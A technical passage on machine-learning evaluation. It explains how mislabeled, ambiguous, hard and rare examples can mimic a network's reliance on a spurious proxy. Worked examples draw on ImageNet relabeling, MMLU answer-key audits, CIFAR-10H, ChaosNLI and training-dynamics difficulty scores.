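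Relabeling removes errors due to bad labels but leaves those due to difficulty and rarity. Stratifying by difficulty leaves the errors due to bad labels, since a 20% noise rate can affect easy and hard images alike. Only the test in the last column separates proxy reliance from all four alternatives, and it requires an experiment on the network. Even then, the feature could be one the network was meant to use.

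Human errors are a fair comparison only if people see the same images under the same conditions. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) discusses CIFAR-10H, a collection of repeated human labels for 10,000 small photographs. Its annotators saw the images at 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the original labels in effect came from the full-size images. The annotators therefore had a harder task, and estimating the Bayes error (the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve) from their disagreement gives a value above the error rate of an actual network.

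The explanations can also be true at the same time. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) proves that noise in the training labels can make a simple linear classifier rely more on a proxy, so finding bad labels does not rule out reliance on a proxy.

### Why the direction of errors matters

A proxy correlated with one class should shift the two classes' error rates in opposite directions. Eyuboglu and colleagues give examples of false positives and false negatives. A classifier that associates birds with sky reports birds in empty skies, and one that detects collapsed lungs from chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment, misses patients who do not yet have a drain.

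Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of images when the animal and background agree and on 30% when they conflict. Its error rate on camels is then 30% with pasture and 5% without, and on cows it is 5% with pasture and 30% without. If the hedge feature marks difficulty equally for both animals, the error rate for each is 33% when the feature is active and 12% when it is not. Error rates by class therefore make the two features easy to tell apart, but the pasture feature would hardly stand out in the pooled data. Across the 2,000 photographs of cows and camels, the error rate is 6.2% with pasture and 5.5% without.

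The direction of the errors is therefore the observational test that best separates a proxy from difficulty or rarity. Difficulty and rarity normally raise errors in both classes, whereas we can predict from the training data which class a proxy should favour. The test also doesn't require a measure of difficulty, which is often the weakest part of a stratified comparison. It is of little use for a feature that isn't associated with any class.

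Hard images can still produce errors in one direction if the network has a default answer. A network trained mostly on cows may answer "cow" whenever the animal is obscured. A hedge feature's activity would then correlate with more errors on camels and fewer on cows, as a proxy's would. Other features that mark obscured animals, such as fog or darkness, can help distinguish the two explanations. If they all predict extra "cow" answers, a default is more likely than a special role for hedges.

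Wrong labels can imitate the pattern more closely, especially when annotators mislabel one class more than the other. Suppose the farm with the red barn has 900 photographs of cows and 100 of camels, and annotators label 20% of the cows "camel" but make no mistakes on camels. A network that ignores the barn and is wrong on 5% of each animal produces these counts:

| Network's answer | True errors | Recorded errors |
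|---|---|---|
| "Cow" | 5 | 176 |
| "Camel" | 45 | 36 |

Barns tend to appear with cows, and the recorded errors are mostly wrong predictions of "cow", as we would expect if the model relied on the barn as a proxy. The true errors are more often cows that the model classified as something else, because there are more cows to misclassify.

The problem remains when noise affects both classes equally. If annotators also mislabel 20% of the camels, the recorded errors are 175 answers of "cow" and 55 of "camel". Using error rates for each label instead of counts does not help, because 180 of the 260 images labeled "camel" are really cows. The direction test therefore requires correct labels. Measured against those, the network's error rate is 5% for each animal, with or without the barn.

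Correcting the test labels will not undo what the network learned from bad training labels. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) gives the probability that a noisy label is "cow" as

(1 − α − β)η + β

where η is the probability that the true class is "cow", α is the share of cows labeled "camel", and β is the share of camels labeled "cow". If α = β and both are below 50%, the result exceeds one half exactly when η does, so the best answer stays the same. If α = 30% and β = 0, it exceeds one half only when η is above 71%. A network that learns these labels well will answer "camel" on an image that has a 65% chance of showing a cow, and its true errors on ambiguous images will lean toward "camel" without any proxy.

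Biased training labels can also turn an irrelevant trait into a proxy. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers mislabeled 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, trained classifiers on these labels, and tested them on clean ones. Accuracy did not fall significantly when the groups were hard to tell apart in the images, but as they became easier to tell apart, it fell more for the mislabeled group, as one would expect if the classifiers had learned a separate rule for that group. A feature for the group's appearance could then correlate with true errors in a consistent direction because the network relies on it, even though the trait predicted the label only because of the mislabeling.

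## Checking the labels: how many recorded errors are errors

Researchers can test directly whether wrong labels explain a feature's association with errors by having people relabel the inputs and then recomputing the association. The association will disappear if it comes only from wrong labels, but it will remain, and may well become stronger, if the network really does err more often when the feature is active.

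### A worked example

Suppose a network is wrong on 10% of 1,000 inputs in a two-class task, and 10% of the labels are wrong, independently of the network's mistakes.

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 810 recorded successes | 90 recorded errors |
| Network wrong | 90 recorded errors | 10 recorded successes |

In half of the dataset's 180 recorded errors, the network is right and the label is wrong. The 820 recorded successes include 10 real errors, in which the network gives the same wrong answer as the label.

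If a feature is active on 80% of the network's true errors and 50% of its correct answers, regardless of whether the label is right, its AUROC for true errors is 0.65. With the original labels, it is active on 65% of recorded errors and 50.4% of recorded successes, so its AUROC is only 0.57. The wrong labels hide about half of the association, and relabeling all 1,000 inputs would restore it.

Researchers often save money by relabeling only the recorded errors. That works well in this example because so few errors are hidden, but it works badly if the network and the annotators tend to make the same mistakes, for instance because the same cue misleads both. Suppose 50 of the 100 true errors are hidden, and the feature is active on all of those and on 30 of the other 50. The true AUROC is still 0.65, but relabeling only the recorded errors gives 0.54. This shortcut can also only remove errors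 from the count, so whenever some errors are hidden, it makes the network look more accurate than it is.

The remedy is to relabel a random sample of recorded successes too. Hidden errors can be rare, so the sample has to be fairly large. In the first example, a random sample of 200 of the 820 successes would contain 2.4 hidden errors on average, with a 6% chance of containing none. Each hidden error found would represent about four in the full set. It also helps to sample separately from successes where the feature is active and where it is inactive, so that neither group is too small.

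New annotators also make mistakes. If they mislabel 5% of the inputs, again independently of the network, relabeling everything reduces the recorded errors from 180 to 140, of which 45 are still false. Subjects such as dog breeds or virology therefore need annotators with specialist knowledge.

Ideally, the annotators also don't know what the network answered. Seeing its answer may make it seem more plausible to them, leading them to reclassify too many errors as successes. Researchers can guard against this by mixing recorded errors with successes and listing the possible labels in random order, without saying where each label came from.

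### Letting a model look for wrong labels

Large datasets are expensive to relabel, so researchers often use a model to pick out suspicious labels. A well-known method is confident learning, which *Confident Learning* (2019) introduced as a way to estimate how often each class carries the label of each other class. In outline, it works like this:

1. Train a model on part of the data and let it assign class probabilities to the rest, so that it never judges an image it has learned from. Repeat until every image has probabilities.
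2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class on images with that label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Flag an image if the model's probability for some other class reaches that class's threshold.

The method revealed label problems in ImageNet, Amazon reviews and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* cites a study in which crowd workers checked labels flagged by confident learning and put ImageNet's label error rate at just over 5.8%. Volkov and colleagues found about twice as many label errors by re-annotating images. They may have applied a different standard, but checking only flagged images also misses any wrong label that matches the model's prediction.

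Using the inspected model to find the bad labels is circular. For example, the network that sorts cows from camels by background alone would give any pasture image a 95% probability of "cow" and any desert image a 98% probability of "camel" if its probabilities matched the training data. Both of confident learning's thresholds are about 93%, so it would flag all 70 of the network's errors as mislabeled, although all 70 labels are right. Anyone who trusted the flags would delete or relabel these images and conclude that the network makes no errors, when it relies entirely on a proxy.

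Holding out the images being judged doesn't help, because a network trained on any large part of this dataset will learn the same rule. A different kind of network might learn it too. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, survey many such detectors and explain that most look for examples that break the regularities a model has learned. They warn that removing rare examples, which also break these regularities, can make the final model worse on underrepresented kinds of input.

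Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, used a simpler version of the idea to clean ImageNet's training set. They split the set into ten parts, trained a strong model on nine, and dropped every image in the tenth whose label differed from the model's answer. Repeating this for each part left about 90% of the images. Training a ResNet-50 on these instead of the full set raised its accuracy from 76.0% to 76.4%, or from 75.9% to 77.4% with ten times as much training. These gains do not show that all the discarded labels were wrong.

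A model's flags can still help people choose which images to check first, but people have to make the final decision because they do not always agree with the flags. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the label errors flagged by confident learning did not match those that humans recognised.

### What relabeling found on ImageNet

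Beyer and colleagues also had people relabel ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The original annotators had only confirmed whether one proposed class was present, which led to labels such as "quill" for a feather boa. Candidates for the new labels, called ReaL ("reassessed labels"), came from six models and the original label, and averaged 7.4 per image. Five crowd workers judged each candidate, and an image could receive more than one label. About 29% of the re-annotated images showed several objects or fitted several synonymous classes.

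A ResNet-50 was 76.1% accurate by the original labels and 82.9% accurate by ReaL. The original labels themselves scored only 90.0%, slightly less than the two best single models of the time. (ReaL leaves out 3,163 images for which the workers' ratings supported no label, so the two tests are not quite the same.)

In a further study, Beyer and colleagues showed raters the models' supposed mistakes, along with the labels and example images of the classes involved. The raters sorted them into clear mistakes, correct answers, and cases they could not decide. Better models made fewer clear mistakes. Raters accepted a substantial share of the remaining answers, and did so much more often when these counted as mistakes under the original labels than under ReaL. The comparison was not blind, because the raters knew which answer was the model's.

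ReaL also has the selection problem described above. Nobody checked the 25,111 images whose original label all the models agreed with, so any wrong label that every model reproduced is still there.

Models may reproduce such labels because they have learned the labelers' habits. Photographs of a desktop computer usually also show a monitor and a keyboard. Someone who named one of the correct objects at random would match the original label "desktop computer" 29.9% of the time, but one leading model matched it 71.1% of the time. If a feature helps a model guess which object is the ImageNet label, its activity will be associated with recorded success, even though the other objects would be equally correct answers.

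Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 recorded mistakes that one large image model made on 20,000 validation images. Experts had already corrected these images' labels once, allowing multiple labels per image. In 221 of the 676 cases, the model gave an answer that no earlier reviewer had considered. Five reviewers voted on each of those and discussed their disagreements, then re-examined the rest. They judged that 298 of the 676 (44%) were not clear errors, because the answer was correct, the case was unclear or the label was faulty.

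Similarly, correct answers and problematic labels accounted for 47 of 100 recorded errors on a newer set of photographs and 92 of 198 new answers from a second model. The reviewers could see the model's answer and its confidence, which may have made them lenient but also helped them notice things they would otherwise have missed. For example, they confirmed one answer of "taxi" by recognising a bridge in the background and looking up what taxis in that city look like. To limit leniency without losing this help, reviewers could label each image before seeing the model's answer, then look at the answer and record whether they change their minds.

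Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they never looked at images where every model matched a wrong label. They did find that 797 validation images have exact copies in the training set with different labels, another sign of how arbitrary the labels can be. A network that remembers the training label will make a recorded error on the validation image. But of the 331 training labels they compared with the expert labels, 66% were acceptable too.

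### How many of the real errors come from a proxy

Of the 378 mistakes that remained after relabeling, Vasudevan and colleagues attributed 78.3% to confusion between similar things, 7.9% to unusual examples of a class, and 13.8%, or 52 mistakes, to spurious correlations. Those 52 are 7.7% of the original 676, so relabeling nearly doubled the share attributed to spurious correlations. These attributions are judgements about what probably misled the model, based on the images and the model's answers, and nobody tested whether it used the suspected cue.

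*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* replaces the reviewers with fixed rules and applies them to 962 models. The rules first remove errors that result from overlapping classes or missing labels. Missing labels alone explain up to 60% of some models' recorded errors. For each remaining error, the rules try four explanations in order of severity and stop at the first that fits:

1. The model confused two similar classes.
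2. The image shows something outside ImageNet's classes, and the model chose a similar class.
3. The object is an unusual example of its class.
4. The model relied on a spurious correlation.

An error counts as spurious if the model's answer and a correct label appear together in more than one other image. One example is the answer "ski" for a picture that shows a ski mask in the mountains but no skis. By this definition, up to 15% of the best models' errors on man-made objects were spurious, and the share was much smaller for living things. The share for man-made objects rose as models became more accurate, presumably because other kinds of error fell faster.

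Choosing the mildest explanation can hide reliance on a proxy. If a network mistakes another dog for a Rhodesian ridgeback because the dog is wearing a collar, it has both confused similar breeds and relied on a proxy, but the rules would record only the confusion. Of the 52 mistakes that the human reviewers called spurious, the rules labeled 7 as spurious, assigned 22 to one of the two kinds of confusion and left 23 unexplained.

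The 23 unexplained mistakes suggest that the rules miss some proxy errors. They would miss a fireboat called an airship because of the cloudy sky behind it, since fireboats and airships seldom appear in the same photograph. They also don't cover errors caused by a missing cue, such as when the network fails to recognise a cow without pasture. The rules can overcount too, since they labeled as spurious 24 mistakes that the reviewers had explained differently. The 15% is therefore a rough estimate of one kind of proxy error, and the true share could be considerably higher.

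### Answer keys and software tests

The same problem affects tests of language models. In a multiple-choice test, the answer key serves as the label. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) checked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used test that covers 57 subjects. Fourteen experts looked for unclear questions, unclear options, questions with no correct answer or more than one, and wrong answer keys. The paper estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. Of the virology questions checked, 57% contained one.

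Gema and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each subject, so their estimate avoids the bias of checking only the questions that models got wrong. The sample also includes questions where a model agrees with a wrong answer key. In law and formal logic, some models matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised the answers. Memorising a wrong key would produce errors that are recorded as correct answers, although a faulty question can be unclear and still have a correct key.

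Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, gave answers that didn't match the answer key on 43% of MMLU's virology questions, but on only 7% of those without faults. A feature that just responds to text about viruses could easily have been associated with the model's recorded errors across MMLU.

Automated tests grade solutions to programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects, chosen after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that at least 59.4% of these problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks models' results, now marks the benchmark "Flawed".

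That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and some of the other 362 may also have flawed tests. OpenAI selected the 138 for being hard to pass, so the audit provides little evidence about tests that are too easy to pass. A vague task description can also allow several reasonable solutions when the tests accept only one. A feature that responds to vague wording would then predict failed tests even when the model's code was good.

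### A probe checked against corrected labels

In the October preprint *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) recomputed an association with errors after correcting labels. They studied probes, small models that learn to predict something from a larger model's internal activity. A probe combines thousands of numbers, so it is not a single feature, but AUROC measures its association with errors in the same way. Two versions of the language model Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each made 144,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems. For both models, a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones reached an AUROC of 0.81 on problems the probe had not seen.

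The automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong, for example when the model wrote "true" and the reference answer was "yes". Correcting these labels raised the AUROC by at most 0.004, so this kind of fault explains almost none of the probes' success. However, the correction was much narrower than a full relabeling, because it covered only known grading faults, all of which turned right answers into recorded errors. Subhnil and colleagues also did not retrain the probes on the corrected labels. Adjusting for difficulty and four other properties of the problems and answers had a much larger effect, reducing the AUROC to 0.73 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger.

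Another result in the preprint changed more when the researchers dealt with the labels. A second classifier used sparse features, similar to SAE units, from one failed attempt at each problem. It predicted whether the problem had been beyond the model's ability from the start or the attempt had gone wrong partway through. The table gives the AUROC on the larger model for this classifier and for the best method that did not use the model's hidden states.

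| Problems included | Classifier | Best method without hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,372 | 0.721 | 0.666 | 0.055 |
| 5,078 without grading faults | 0.700 | 0.617 | 0.083 |

Removing the fifth of the problems that were faulty lowered both scores but widened the gap between them. The grader's mistakes may be predictable from a question's wording, in which case the rival method had partly been predicting grading faults. Or the removed problems may have been easier to classify from their text. Subhnil and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

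Neither Barlow's analysis nor the later comparison of core and spurious activity includes a check of this kind for a single feature. Such a check would be manageable for the buckle feature. Annotators would relabel the roughly 400 misclassified purses and a sample of the 900 that the network got right, without knowing which were which. The researchers would then recompute the error rates for strong and weak buckle activity, which originally differed by 21 points. If the gap came mainly from suitcases labeled "purse", it would shrink once those images were removed. To be thorough, the researchers would also have to search similar classes, such as wallets, for mislabeled purses.

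## Annotator disagreement as a measure of ambiguity

A second annotator can settle whether a picture labeled "purse" really shows a suitcase, but not whether a humped shape in the haze is a cow or a camel if careful people split 60/40 over it. Two randomly chosen annotators will agree on such an image 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Relabeling these images once will therefore change nearly half of the labels and seem to reveal many mistakes, although the new labels are no better than the old ones. A feature that responds to haze would predict the model's errors about as well under the new labels as under the old ones.

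When many people label each image, researchers can see how their answers vary. They can then check whether a feature's association with errors comes only from the images on which people disagree.

### Label distributions and entropy

The label distribution of an input is the share of annotators who choose each class. Its entropy measures how much they disagree:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share for one class and the sum runs over all classes. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 bit when annotators split evenly between two classes. For splits of 95/5 and 60/40 it is

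H(95/5) = 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.29 bits

H(60/40) = 0.60 × 0.737 + 0.40 × 1.322 = 0.97 bits

Entropy rises steeply near unanimity and then flattens, so a 60/40 split has almost the same entropy as an even one. This means entropy is not proportional to the number of recorded errors that ambiguity causes. Between a 95/5 split and a 60/40 split, the Bayes error (the lowest achievable error rate) rises eightfold, from 5% to 40%, while entropy rises only 3.4-fold. The majority's share is easier to interpret when there are two classes, but entropy is more useful when there are many, because it also reflects how the minority's labels are spread across the other classes.

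### Two datasets with many labels per input

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 human judgments of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about 51 judgments per image. Each participant sorted 200 images into ten classes, with an obvious image every 20 trials as an attention check. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are tiny and blurry. People make few mistakes on sharp photographs of distinct objects, so a small number of responses to such photographs would reveal little disagreement.

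A network can choose the same class as most people and still be far too confident, or not confident enough. Networks trained on the full distributions of annotators' labels were much less confident in their wrong answers than networks trained on single labels, and only slightly less confident in their right ones.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a similar dataset for language with 100 labels for each of 4,645 examples. Most of the examples concern natural language inference (NLI), in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers wanted to measure disagreement, so they could not use agreement to judge the quality of the annotators' work. Instead, they mixed in examples on which more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed, and blocked anyone who got fewer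 than 75% of these right.

The language models of the time matched the majority label on about 90% of the examples with the most annotator agreement, but on only about 50% to 60% of those with the least. Most of the errors the models shared were on examples with low agreement.

Ambiguity does not explain all of the models' errors. For 200 of the examples from MNLI, one of the source datasets, a new group of annotators supplied another 100 labels per example. Their majority label matched the first group's on 86% of these examples, while the best model matched the first group's on only 64% of the full MNLI set. The new annotators' majority therefore predicted the first group's much better than the models did, even though Nie and colleagues had selected examples on which only three of the original five annotators agreed.

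### Separating mistakes from legitimate disagreement

A 95/5 split between two labels may mean that 5% of annotators had a defensible reading of the input, or that they made a mistake. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to tell these cases apart in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators labeled 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations without names and judged whether each explanation made sense. A label counted as an error if every annotator who had given it rejected their own explanation.

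By this standard, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (14.7%) were errors. But an average of 1.5 labels per pair remained valid, so much of the disagreement was legitimate. These rates would be lower in ordinary data, because ChaosNLI had selected pairs with low agreement.

The line between the two is uncertain. In one text, a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and annotators judged whether preprints "can cost as much as $5". One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text gives the price as 5 or 6 cents, but later rejected this reasoning. Two of the other three accepted it. If the test is instead whether at least two of the other three annotators accept an explanation, the number of errors rises from 129 to 236.

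The preprint *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these annotations. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous pairs as on other pairs. Part of this difference is circular, since the researchers identified the ambiguous pairs from the same annotations. When they counted only labels that annotators themselves later rejected, the odds of a mistake on ambiguous pairs were 0.68 times those on other pairs. A minority label on an ambiguous input is therefore weak evidence of a mistake.

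The same analysis shows a weakness in using self-rejection to define errors. The self-rejection rate varied widely among the four annotators but hardly at all between sentence pairs, so it may largely reflect how strict each annotator was with their own work.

The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) gave both jobs to language models, which wrote explanations for nearly every possible label, including implausible ones, then scored their own explanations. Raising the cutoff for discarding low-scoring explanations to about 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, brought the label distributions closer to those in ChaosNLI, but raising it further made the match worse. Removing the errors that the models found also improved later training more than removing those that people found. This could make the method practical for large datasets, but using it to study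 a language model's own errors is risky. If the validating model relies on the same proxy as the model under study, it may give high scores to the labels that the proxy favours.

### Disputes over whether a model erred

People can also disagree about whether a model's answer is wrong. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) analysed a competition in which contestants looked for mistakes in machine-made image labels such as "bird", "lipstick" and "nurse". Contestants submitted 10,668 distinct image-label pairs. One group of raters judged whether each label fitted its image. For 8,326 of the pairs, another group saw a machine's verdict on the label and judged whether the machine was right.

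When Parrish and colleagues combined both groups, 38.5% of the pairs had no two-thirds majority. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.20 when raters judged the machine and a little under 0.5 in the other task. The two groups reached different overall verdicts on 35.8% of the pairs they both judged. For nearly all of these pairs, one group's verdict was clear and the other's was unclear. For only 15 did one group say "yes" and the other "no". For one image, 63% of the first group could not tell whether it showed a bird, while 93% of the second group said it did.

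Besides the change in the question's wording, the second group contained different people and judged pairs that had already divided raters or on which a model disagreed with the majority. Answers also varied by location, and for one image, 92% of American raters accepted the label "bird" while 86% of Indian raters were unsure. Contestants had picked images that they expected to cause trouble, so disputes would be rarer in an ordinary test set. Still, a researcher listing a model's true errors would get noticeably different lists from the two groups' verdicts.

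### Recomputing the association

A check for ambiguity can proceed as follows.

1. Collect labels from many people for every input, or for a random sample, without showing them the model's answer.
2. Compute each input's label distribution.
3. Keep the inputs with near-unanimous labels, for example those on which at least 95% of annotators agree.
4. Count the model's answer as an error if it differs from the majority's.
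5. Recompute the feature's association with errors on these inputs and compare it with the original.

Suppose a haze feature is active on 1,000 of 2,000 images. Half of the images where it is active are ambiguous, meaning that annotators split 60/40 on the label, compared with a tenth of the others. The network gives the majority answer on every ambiguous image, but each original label comes from one randomly chosen annotator, so 40% of these answers are recorded as errors. On clear images, the network is wrong 9% of the time when the feature is active and 4% when it is inactive.

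| Images | Errors, feature active | Errors, feature inactive | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 245 of 1,000 (24.5%) | 76 of 1,000 (7.6%) | 16.9 points | 0.66 |
| 1,400 near-unanimous | 45 of 500 (9.0%) | 36 of 900 (4.0%) | 5.0 points | 0.61 |

Ambiguity accounts for most of the gap, but 5 points remain. Filtering also removed three quarters of the recorded errors, so the estimate is less precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 8 points. The remaining gap could come from proxy reliance, or from unambiguous images being harder for the network when there is haze.

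Researchers can score the model against the label distribution instead of discarding the disputed images. One such score is the share of annotators who disagree with the model's answer, minus the share who disagree with the majority answer. If 60% of annotators call an image a cow and 40% call it a camel, the answer "cow" scores 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and "camel" scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

Peterson and colleagues used cross-entropy, which takes account of the probability q that the model gives to each class:

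cross-entropy = −Σ p log q

The cross-entropy between the annotators' label distribution and a model's predictions is lowest when the two match exactly, and it then equals the entropy of the label distribution. Researchers have to subtract that entropy before testing a feature. Otherwise, a feature that responds to haze will predict high cross-entropy even for a model that matches the annotators, because annotators disagree more about hazy images.

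Averages over all images can still be misleading. In the example, if we treat near-unanimous labels as unanimous, the simple score averages 4.5% when the feature is active and 3.6% when it is inactive. The gap is under 1 point because the network scores 0 on every ambiguous image, and half of the images with an active feature are ambiguous. Comparing images with the same level of agreement shows the 5-point gap on the clear ones.

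### Where the check can fail

With few annotators, chance has a large effect on the measured entropy. If people split 60/40 on an image, three annotators will all agree 28% of the time, and five will all agree 9% of the time. If the split is 95/5, five annotators will fail to agree 23% of the time. For the ChaosNLI pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed, collecting 100 new labels changed the majority label in 25% of the pairs from one source and 32% of those from the other. In one pair, a woman wearing headphones sits on a bench, and annotators had to decide whether it follows that she is listening to music. Three of the first five thought it did, but 93 of the next 100 disagreed.

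More labels do not help if annotators share a bias. If people also guess "cow" whenever a blurred animal stands on grass, they may agree with the network and with one another but all be wrong. The way researchers ask the question can also produce false agreement. In the preprint *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, at least 11 annotators classified each object after seeing a proposed class. Compared with annotators who saw no proposal, they tended to favor the proposed class. This bias was clear for everyday photographs in one dataset and for kitchen objects in another, but weak or absent in a set of street scenes. A statistical correction removed up to about half of it.

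An input can also be easy for people and hard for a model. Parrish and colleagues tested six Google image models. Their raters reached a clear verdict on 6,564 image–label pairs, and all six models got the same 710 of these wrong. At least a quarter of the raters attributed the error to a similar-looking shape for 389 of the 710 pairs, and to over-reliance on the background for 212. These attributions are guesses, but the errors show that human agreement cannot be used to measure how hard an image is for a network.

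Filtering may also remove the best evidence of proxy reliance. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) collected new annotations for 10,000 ImageNet images in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* and found that 2,156 contained objects from more than one labeled class. In 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label. Models still predicted the ImageNet label much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. For example, when a soldier wore a pickelhaube (a spiked helmet), people tended to name the uniform, while models tended to name the helmet. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the models had learned that uniforms often appear in ImageNet's pickelhaube pictures, but pickelhaubes seldom appear in its uniform pictures. A filter that kept only images whose label matched the main object chosen by most annotators would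 remove these cases.

The same problem arises if the cow and camel network uses the background only when the animal is hard to make out. The errors this causes will then be on disputed images, so filtering those images out will also remove the association between the background and the errors. The disputed images can still reveal that the network uses the background. Suppose annotators vote "cow" half the time on these images, with or without pasture, while the network answers "cow" on 90% of those with pasture and 10% of those without. The background is then associated with the network's answers but not with the annotators' votes, even though the annotators can't agree on which of the network's answers are wrong.

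## Measuring difficulty and rarity, and matching on them

Some images are hard for a network even though every annotator gives them the same label. In the haze example, among images that annotators agreed on, errors were still 5 points more common when the haze feature was active, perhaps because haze makes animals harder to recognise. To test this, researchers can give each image a difficulty score and compare only images with similar scores. Some confounding remains if the score measures difficulty badly, and matching on a score that depends on the proxy removes the effect the researchers are looking for.

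### Difficulty scores

Many difficulty scores come from watching a network train. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded the probability p that a language model gave to the dataset's label after each of E epochs, or passes through the training data. They summarised it by its mean and standard deviation:

confidence: μ = (1/E) Σ p

variability: σ = √[(1/E) Σ (p − μ)²]

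If p is 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 over four epochs, confidence is 0.55 and variability is 0.30. Swayamdipta and colleagues call examples with high variability "ambiguous", meaning that p changes a lot between epochs, not that people disagree about the label. Examples with low variability are "easy-to-learn" if confidence is high and "hard-to-learn" if it is low. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, low confidence often coincided with disagreement among annotators, and variability added little information once confidence was known.

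*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced prediction depth, a measure of how early in the network an answer is settled. Each layer's prediction is the most common class among the 30 training images with the most similar internal representations at that layer. The prediction depth is the earliest layer at which this prediction matches the network's final answer and still matches it at every later layer. Answers with a low depth are more often right, but a network can also settle on a wrong answer early. The paper describes a type of image that "looks like a different class", which has a low depth when it is held out of training and a high depth when it is included. This type includes mislabeled images, but also images of birds against a blue sky, which networks classified as airplanes.

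Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, measure how sensitive a network's output for a class is to each pixel at several points in training. They take the standard deviation for each pixel across those points, average over the pixels, and score each image by comparing its average with those of other images in the same class. Networks misclassify high-scoring images more often. These images tend to have cluttered backgrounds, partly hidden objects or unusual viewpoints, so the score mixes difficulty with rarity. The score's relation to errors also depends on the stage of training, since high-scoring images had lower error rates when Agarwal and colleagues used only the first three epochs.

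The error rate of other models is easier to interpret. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on random subsets of the data and counted how often the networks that had not trained on an image classified it correctly. This estimates the chance of an error directly, but it also counts wrong labels, and mistakes the networks make because they rely on the same proxy, as difficulty.

Researchers can also measure difficulty by how often people answer correctly under a time limit, or by how long they take. Nearly everyone gets a clear photograph right, so response time may distinguish between images when accuracy cannot. Neither measure depends on what any network has learned, but researchers still need corrected labels to judge human accuracy.

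The choice of training-based score may matter less than their variety suggests. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) compared these scores in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* and found that a single dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation among them. Combining several scores is therefore unlikely to correct a fault they all share.

### Hard examples and wrong labels

Swayamdipta and colleagues also tested whether low confidence reveals wrong labels. They flipped 1% of the training labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences with two options, and retrained the model. The model had low confidence in the flipped labels, and a simple classifier that used only confidence perfectly separated examples with flipped labels from the rest. But they had flipped labels only on easy-to-learn examples, so the classifier rarely had to distinguish mislabeled examples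 from hard, correctly labeled ones.

With the original labels, the classifier flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples and about 15,000 of 500,000 SNLI examples. Two of the researchers then relabeled a sample without seeing the original labels or the classifier's outputs.

| Dataset | Flagged examples judged mislabeled or ambiguous | Unflagged examples judged mislabeled or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
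| WinoGrande | 67% | 13% |
| SNLI | 76% | 4% |

(The paper describes drawing 50 flagged examples from each dataset, which does not fit with only 31 in WinoGrande, so that 67% is less certain.)

Between a quarter and a third of the flagged examples therefore had correct, unambiguous labels and were just hard for the model. The rest included both mislabeled and ambiguous examples. One hard-to-learn sentence says that Jason, unlike Joel, got into debt because someone managed his fortune poorly, and the label wrongly identifies that person as Joel. In another sentence, either name would fit.

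Confidence groups hard and mislabeled examples together because it only measures how far the model agrees with the label. It is low both when the model is wrong and when the model is right but the label is wrong. If researchers match on confidence before correcting the labels, a feature that marks mislabeled images may lose its association with errors, leading them to wrongly attribute that association to difficulty.

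### Why networks memorize rare examples

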